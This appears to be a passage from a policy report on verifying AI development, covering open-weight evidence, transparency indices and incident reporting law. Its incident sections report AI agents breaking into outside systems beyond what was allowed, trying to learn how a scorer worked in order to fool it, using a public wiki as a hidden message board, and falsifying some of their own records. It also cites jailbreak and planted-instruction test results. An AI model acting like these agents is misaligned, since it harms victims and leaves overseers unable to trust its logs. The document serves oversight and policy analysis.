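The same committee would have considerable power over its critics. Suppose it decides that a new training method is dangerous, and an outside scientist disagrees. The scientist might need to run a prohibited experiment to prove her point, and could not publish the results. She also could not easily check the committee's evidence. The technical body could give governments a summary of its tests, but would release details to the public only if its head thought this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A regulator that can discuss its evidence with few people may, like METR's small team, miss things that others would notice.

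Scher and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but parts of the draft reduce the problem. Each country would have a representative in the division that defines restricted research, and researchers could ask that division to clarify or change a boundary. The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations from the compute limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, and they propose narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave control of superintelligence with between one and ten people. Even if they are right, the committee could still make bad decisions that outsiders could not correct.

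American courts might also object. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in private. Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent for the research ban they propose, but note that it is unresolved whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

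### Evidence that a ban would remove

Inspectors use what developers publish. Scher and colleagues based their estimate of 5,000 technical staff partly on the contributor lists for six AI models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The lists contain 2,708 names in total. Companies such as Anthropic and xAI had not published enough detail for a similar count, so the team had to guess the rest. If laboratories stopped publishing, inspectors would find it harder to work out whom to interview or to notice that a well-known scientist had moved to a military institute.

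MIRI's ban would also make a halt in publication less informative. When a country's scientists suddenly stop publishing on a subject, as physicists did during the Second World War, outsiders may suspect a secret project. Under the ban, scientists in every country that kept the treaty would stop publishing prohibited research, just as they would in a country with a covert project, so the absence of papers would not help outsiders judge which countries had one.

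The draft would replace some of this evidence with private reports. Governments would have to make controlled research available to the coalition, developers would show their code before monitored runs, and the technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. The two governments might well learn more about declared work, including work that companies now keep secret. Academics, journalists and smaller countries would learn less, and would have to rely on the two governments to notice violations and to report them even when it was inconvenient.

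## What released weights and papers let outsiders establish

What outsiders can learn from a release today determines how much they would lose if developers stopped publishing. They can read some facts directly from the weights. Other facts appear only in the developer's paper, so outsiders must trust the developer or look for evidence elsewhere.

In the table, "settled" means a competent outsider can establish the fact without trusting the developer. "Bounded" means the outsider can rule out some answers but can't find the exact one.

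| Claim | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Settled | The files contain every parameter and the settings for running the model |
| Capabilities | Bounded | Tests show the least that the model can do |
| Resistance to misuse | Bounded | Tests can find weaknesses but can't prove that there are no others |
| Descent from another model | Settled if both models' weights are public; otherwise usually left open | Copied weights leave clear traces, but copied answers may not |
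| Training compute | Bounded | The files give the model's size, but only the developer knows how much text it used |
| Training data | Mostly left open | The model may recite some of it |
| Hardware | Left open | Different chips can produce equivalent weights |
| Total spending | Left open | The files hold no record of prices or failed experiments |

### Size and architecture

An open-weight release normally includes a configuration file, a short list of the settings that software needs to run the model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses Kimi K3's file to describe how the model handles long texts. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 keep a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, and the other 24 can access all of it.

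Outsiders can also check the model size that a developer reports. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Only a small share is active because most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

A configuration file for a DeepSeek model of this design on Hugging Face lists 61 layers, of which all but the first three have experts. Each of those 58 layers has 256 experts to choose from and uses eight per token, plus one that always runs. An expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. This gives:

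- Experts to choose from: 58 × 256 × 44.04 million = 654 billion parameters
- Experts at work on each token: 58 × 9 × 44.04 million = 23 billion parameters

The rest of the network accounts for the remaining 17 billion total parameters and 14 billion active parameters. DeepSeek could not have misreported these numbers for long, because a model with the wrong settings doesn't run.

### Capabilities

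In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) ran the weights on cloud servers and describes no help from DeepSeek beyond its publicly recommended settings. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

CAISI then ran nine benchmarks in five fields, having chosen them before it saw any results. Two of them were not public. The table shows how the model compared with two closed American ones on some of the tests:

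| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

To combine the results, CAISI used a method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the model's probability of solving the task depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores, on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. So on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed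 about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

DeepSeek's own tests put its model about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The exact lag depends on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them, and CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. DeepSeek can rerun the public tests but not PortBench, whose questions are private. Private questions make a test harder to game, but they also prevent the tested laboratory from checking the result. To test each other's models, American and Chinese laboratories would have to agree on who holds the questions.

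Evaluators can learn less about a model before its weights are public. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, noted that nobody could fully check many of Moonshot's performance claims until the weights came out.

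Even this limited test added to what Moonshot had claimed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came close to the best models on popular benchmarks and was second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work, but was much further behind at hacking. On 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

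### Resistance to misuse

CAISI had already tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, it ran the weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's online service, and compared them with four American models. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that when testers used jailbreaks, the DeepSeek model with the best defences complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. It also reports that AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

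Results like these prove that a model is vulnerable to the attacks the testers tried. If the model resisted those attacks, that would prove less, because another attack might work and users can remove an open model's safeguards anyway.

In the Kimi K3 assessment, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. To compare an open model with a closed one on equal terms, a government therefore still needs help from the closed model's developer.

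### Rakuten AI 3.0 and tests of descent

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 and described it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government programme paid part of the training cost, according to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026). In the model's online description, Rakuten wrote that it had built on "the best from the open-source community" but did not say which model it had used.

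Users identified it the same day. According to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, some in Japan became suspicious because the model described China's claim to a disputed group of islands alongside Japan's. They opened the configuration file and found DeepSeek V3. The sizes Rakuten listed, 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active, also match DeepSeek's. After users complained, Rakuten added a notice with DeepSeek's copyright. DeepSeek's licence allows companies to adapt and sell the model, so users complained mainly that Rakuten had not given credit.

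A matching configuration file shows only that two models have the same design. A company could borrow DeepSeek's design and train its own weights from scratch. The copyright notice and Rakuten's statement that it started from open-source work make it very unlikely that Rakuten did this. If a company denied copying, outsiders could compare the two models' weights directly.

Such a comparison works because developers start training from random numbers, and traces of those numbers remain in the finished model. Comparing one grid of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers from each of two models gives about 14.7 million pairs. If the models are unrelated and the numbers vary independently, the correlation between the grids will typically be about 1 ÷ √14,700,000, or 0.00026. Even a correlation of 0.01 would be about 38 times as large, far too large to be due to chance.

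A company could disguise a copied model by reordering its artificial neurons, which scrambles the grids of weights without changing the model's answers. Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang (2025) developed tests for this problem in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their basic tests calculate how likely a resemblance would be if two models had started from separate random numbers. These tests correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models. Another test matches neurons by how they respond to the same text. It can still find a copy if someone has disguised it or retrained some layers from scratch, but the probabilities it gives are no longer exact.

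These tests don't detect distillation, because it copies a model's answers, not its weights. On 22 July 2026 Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Outsiders couldn't compare the two models' weights because Anthropic keeps Fable's private. Even if the accusation were true, the weights probably wouldn't match.

The better evidence would be in Anthropic's account records. Hamit reports that the company previously accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Anyone with the weights could look for a known watermark in Kimi K3's output. But developers also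 train on web pages that contain AI-written text, so a resemblance does not prove deliberate copying. Because the two models came out so close together, some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities.

### How much computing DeepSeek-V3 took

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful historical test of how far outsiders can check a claim about training compute, because its developer published unusually precise figures. A common formula multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error. DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

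6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek says this stage took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-seconds gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. An H800 peaks at about 990 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for part of the work. The chips therefore ran at 17% to 35% of their top speed, which is plausible because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

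The calculation could have exposed a false claim. If DeepSeek had reported 400,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed to perform almost 2,300 trillion operations a second, more than an H800 can do. But the calculation can't show that the reported figures are true, because a company could choose a false token count and a false number of chip-hours that are consistent with each other. Outsiders can confirm the 37 billion parameters from the files, but they must rely on DeepSeek for the other two figures.

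*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) takes a slightly more independent approach. It estimates the token count at 13.4 trillion, using a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. From this it predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported for the entire training run. The agreement makes the company's figures more believable, but the rule only describes an efficient choice, and DeepSeek could have trained on much more or much less text.

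Outsiders may not need to know a model's exact training compute to tell whether it crossed a legal threshold, though they depend much more on the developer's word when the model is close to one. DeepSeek would have had to use about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it reported, to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the speed calculated above, that would have taken its cluster of 2,048 chips more than five months instead of less than two. The model's compute would fall below the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty only if DeepSeek had overstated its token count more than threefold, and a developer trying to look compliant would have no reason to do that.

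### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training as $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, which include the later stages of training, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* used a lower price and valued a run of similar size at $2.9 million, but neither figure is a record of what the company paid.

DeepSeek says its cost figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. Its cost table also has no entry for training the R1-series model whose reasoning it distilled into V3. A developer may try many designs before the final run, and the finished weights contain no record of those that failed.

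DeepSeek disclosed more in a peer-reviewed paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It said that turning the V3 base model into R1 had taken about 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800 chips, which it valued at $294,000. It also acknowledged using older Nvidia A100 chips for preparatory work with a smaller model. In reply to reviewers, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but said that the web pages used to train the base model might contain AI-written text.

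Peer reviewers got answers that nobody could have found in the weights. But reviewers don't visit the data centre, read the power meters or audit the accounts, so the chip-hours and the denial remain the company's claims.

### Training data

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens as high-quality and diverse. Outsiders can learn a little more by prompting the model to continue passages from particular books or websites. If it reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, it almost certainly saw that text in training. It may also have seen passages it can't reproduce, because it didn't memorise them.

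Behaviour can provide weaker evidence. Rakuten's users correctly suspected a Chinese model from its answer about the islands, but a model could also learn to mention both sides' claims from ordinary Japanese or English sources. The difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on public and private tests might mean its developer trained on questions like the public ones, or only that the private tests were harder for it.

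A rule that required developers to leave certain material out of training, such as detailed instructions for making pathogens, would be especially hard to check from released weights and papers, because an outsider would have to show that something was absent from trillions of tokens. An inspector with access to the training data could search it.

### The chips behind Kimi K3

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls keep from Chinese companies, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The weights came out five days later, but outsiders could not have used them to check these accusations.

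Different chips can produce equivalent weights, and the weights file doesn't contain the chips' serial numbers or addresses. DeepSeek-V3's main training stage took 2,048 chips about 54 days. About 683 chips that were three times as fast could have done the same work in the same time. Even a good estimate of Kimi K3's training compute would therefore fit many combinations of chips and time.

The number format of a model's weights is only weak evidence of which chips trained it. *RakutenAI 3.0 NVFP4*, posted by the Hugging Face user rakuten-junliu, is a compressed version of Rakuten's model in a format designed for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. The same file also runs on two older generations of chips. A developer can also convert a model to a new format after training it on other chips.

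Papers can help if the developer chooses to describe its hardware. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from a South Korean government project, says that the developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 860,000 chip-hours. If each chip averaged 900 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its top speed with 16-bit numbers, the run would have taken about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider can compare this with the compute implied by the model's size and token count. But the actual run may have differed from the plan, and a company that had broken export controls would be unlikely to publish the evidence.

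Most of the public evidence about Moonshot's chips came from other sources:

- The Information, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips including Blackwell models. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, it cited people familiar with the matter, who said that the company had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers.
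- Bloomberg found documents filed with Chinese regulators in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for 432 million yuan, as The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* reports.
- The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips through unofficial channels, according to Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

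The filings are better evidence than an anonymous account, but Moonshot signed those contracts in August, after it had launched Kimi K3. The filings show that it had access to advanced chips that summer, but not which chips it used to train K3. To establish that, investigators would need to see the cloud providers' records or the training logs, or to have monitored the data centre during training.

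### Why a hosted service may differ from the released file

Most people use an open model through a website or a paid service, and can't see which weights the operator is running. The operator may add instructions and filters, connect the model to search, or replace it with a newer version. The operator may also compress the weights to save money, which can change the model's answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers to the same prompts from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave detectably different answers. The tests could not show whether the cause was compression, a changed setting or a mistake.

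An operator might even use a different model. KOCPC, a technology blog, reported that Japanese users claimed Rakuten's website was probably running a Claude or GPT model instead of Rakuten AI 3.0, though nobody appears to have confirmed this. Website users can only investigate such a claim by comparing answers, whereas anyone with a downloaded file can settle the question by comparing hashes.

A safety test of either the released weights or the service therefore doesn't establish that the other is safe. A regulator concerned about the public's everyday use of a model should test the service, but testing the weights matters more if the concern is what attackers could do with them after removing the safeguards.

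### A floor under a developer's capability, but no ceiling

A released model proves that its developer can build or obtain something at least that capable. It doesn't show the developer's best model, because a company can keep a stronger one for its own use or hold it back until the company is ready to sell it.

In V3's technical report, published in December 2024, DeepSeek said it had improved the model's reasoning by distilling from a model in the R1 series. It did not publish R1's weights until the following month. Someone who had only tested V3 would have underestimated what the company could do, but could have learned about the other model by reading the report carefully. Moonshot, too, was already planning a much larger successor to Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to The Information's sources.

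The eight-month lag that CAISI measured is between released models. The gap between the best models inside Chinese and American laboratories could be smaller or larger, depending on how long each side waits to release them.

Test scores are also a lower bound on what the released model itself can do. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten when the testers let it process up to 100 million tokens. With a larger limit, better tools or further training, it might succeed more often. But the simulation had no defenders, so success there doesn't mean the model could break into a well-protected company.

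A release can more easily show that a developer broke a rule than that it followed one. If a treaty banned models that could reliably carry out a certain kind of attack, and a company published one that did, anyone could demonstrate the violation by testing it. But a state with a forbidden model in a hidden data centre could publish the same modest, legal models as a state that was keeping the treaty, and outsiders could not tell the two states apart by testing those releases.

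## Whether voluntary publication and leaks give a complete and timely record

Outsiders can't learn from testing a released model which stronger models its developer is keeping back, or what went wrong while the company was testing them. The company publishes some of this information, and victims, journalists or employees reveal some of the rest.

### What companies choose to publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The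 index team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, using AI agents to search for information and people to review it.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta came in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

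The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The 2024 figure was also unusually high because the team asked companies to submit reports that year, and in response the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Companies evidently had information that they were willing to release but did not release until the team asked for it.

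Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how their models are used and with what effects. Many proposed rules depend on training compute, so a regulator who relied on voluntary publication would often lack the number needed to apply them. Companies say more about their safety tests, but often not enough for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

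Companies that publish weights do not necessarily publish these other facts. IBM and AI21 Labs, which offer open models, averaged 81 points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba might have scored higher if they had written their own reports, but Meta did write one.

The index also gives a company credit for stating its training compute without establishing that the figure is true.

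### Delays and gaps in research papers

Leading companies have also become more guarded about what they publish. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, which had published much of the research behind modern AI, had tightened its review of papers. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that generative AI papers the company considered strategic now had to wait six months before publication. The company replied that its policies still let its teams publish.

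Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the closed frontier, so competitors might already have matched a result by the time a paper explaining it appeared six months later. An inspector who relied on papers would therefore learn about new methods late.

Selective publication may distort the record more than delay does. The researchers also said that the company was reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. If they are right, someone who has read every paper the company published may have too favourable a view of its models.

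### How five incidents became known

In 2026, several companies' AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. These cases show how long a serious failure can take to become public, and who discloses it.

| Incident | When it happened | First word outside the company | Delay from the start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July | 5 days | The victim |
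| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | 4 September | 116 days | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days | Notice to the Australian government |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic |
| Incident in Google's test of Gemini | May | September | 3 to 5 months | A press report, which Google confirmed |

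Hugging Face, the victim, was by far the fastest to disclose the incident. It found the intruder in its own systems and could publish without anyone's consent, though it did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the other companies to check their records, or made it easier for them to admit what they already knew.

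A company may disclose an incident late because it didn't notice it sooner, so a long delay doesn't prove that the company hid something. In the German case, however, two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach (*Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*). OpenAI replied that it had disclosed relevant incidents and acted in good faith.

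The German case is also the best evidence for what outsiders can do without any access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and three colleagues searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that they counted 14,666 changes by 3,103 agents on DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit, and that the agents had been using it as a message board. About half of the agents chose names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

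The researchers could do this only because the agents had written on a public website. In the Hugging Face case, the agents exchanged messages inside OpenAI's own systems, where no outsider could have found them. If those agents had stopped before attacking another company, no victim could have reported them either.

The table can include only incidents that somebody revealed. Nobody outside the companies knows how many others there were, and some may never become public, so the delays in the table may not be typical.

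### What METR found at OpenAI

OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack, so their report can be compared with what the public already knew. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

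The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that recorded individual agents' actions and reasoning. These let them add to the public account in several ways:

- Scale: OpenAI had said in July that a combination of models was responsible. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.
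- Motive: the early explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to know how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.
- Concealment: the agents researched ways to alter the records of their own activity. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsified passages.

The finding about concealment means that, in any scheme that relies on logs, a developer could hand over complete records in good faith and still give inspectors some false ones. In this case, few passages were falsified, and the investigators could identify them by comparing them with other evidence.

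The investigators also had to ask for more data before they could reach these conclusions. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The team questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, and its second private report pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. A reader of a published report can't get missing data this way.

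As with METR's Frontier Risk Report, the company set limits. OpenAI could remove any private information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says nothing OpenAI removed was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to events from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators did not examine how the company had responded or what it planned to fix. The San Francisco news site Mission Local points out that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the site that the inquiry left open what OpenAI knew and when.

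METR acknowledges other weaknesses. The team had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next incident. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

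The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. Investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data for signs that similar behaviour had appeared earlier. METR did much less than this in August, but it still gave the public an understanding of the attack that they could not have got from Hugging Face's account or OpenAI's first announcement.

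### Which incidents California requires developers to report

The Hugging Face inquiry depended on OpenAI's consent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is supposed to make some reports compulsory. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

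- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
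- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The form need only include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek in court.

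On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could apply. They thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public reports did not specify whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought it would be even harder to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

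METR answered part of that question 16 days after the hearing, when it published its evidence that agents had falsified some of their own records. This makes the case for a mandatory report stronger than it looked in July, although the question about catastrophic risk remains. The episode also illustrates a flaw that Arnold and Llerena identify in the law. To know whether to file a report, a developer must first know whether a model was deceptive and what that implies about catastrophic risk. Often only an investigation can establish those facts, and the report is supposed to help start that investigation.

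Mission Local reports that, among the other incidents, the Act did not cover the German case or the breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models. It could cover the Medicare and Gemini cases only if somebody was physically hurt, the damage was enormous, or the models had deceived their developers in the way the Act describes.

Even a mandatory report would not have given the public the news sooner. If OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack on the day it announced it, the report would have been due within 15 days, by 5 August. It would also have been exempt from California's public records law. The state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the emergency office to publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents once a year, with the first report due on 1 January 2027.

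A deadline would help more with an incident that a company has discovered but would prefer not to announce, as Reuters' sources describe in the German case, than with one it has not noticed. The 15 days start at discovery, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can leave an incident unreported for months without missing the deadline.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not, but OpenAI opposed it and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report, before any harm occurs, anything likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure. In return, they would accept slower and partly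 anonymous reports, so that companies could deal with an emergency first and would have less reason to avoid looking for problems.

### Europe's broader duty

The EU's AI Act has a less specific rule, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this rule since 2 August 2026. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face attack reportable under the Act and note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. But they warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

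OpenAI also filed a report about the German wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September, three days after the researchers published, but would not say when the report had arrived. It is therefore unclear whether the regulator first learned of the incident from a report filed under the law or from the researchers. Either way, the filing supports the researchers' conclusion that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

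Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the EU's AI Act is also not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The article quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

The AI Office can, however, ask for more than a company offers. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after the summer's incidents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Some legal experts dispute whether the Act applies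 to these incidents, so the companies may contest later requests.

### How whistleblower protection makes leaks more useful

An anonymous leak can alert the public to a problem without giving anyone a way to resolve it. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine its agents' behavior more widely but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Readers cannot tell which account is right, but an official who could interview the same people, see their documents and question the company might be able to.

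SB 53 protects some employees who report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employees need reasonable cause for their belief, but they don't need proof. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and show the reports to directors every quarter.

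The law also makes retaliation easier to challenge. If a company dismisses an employee after she speaks to the attorney general, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

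However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem by chance may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law. The new rules do not protect disclosures to journalists either, so Reuters' sources could not have relied on them.

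The high threshold for catastrophic risk also weakens protection for employees who report incidents. An employee who knew about the German wiki in August could have told the attorney general, but OpenAI might have argued that agents posting messages on a programmers' website posed no danger of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. If SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, its silence did not violate the Act either. The employee would then have been least protected in the kind of case where the company did not have to report and the state depended on her to do so.

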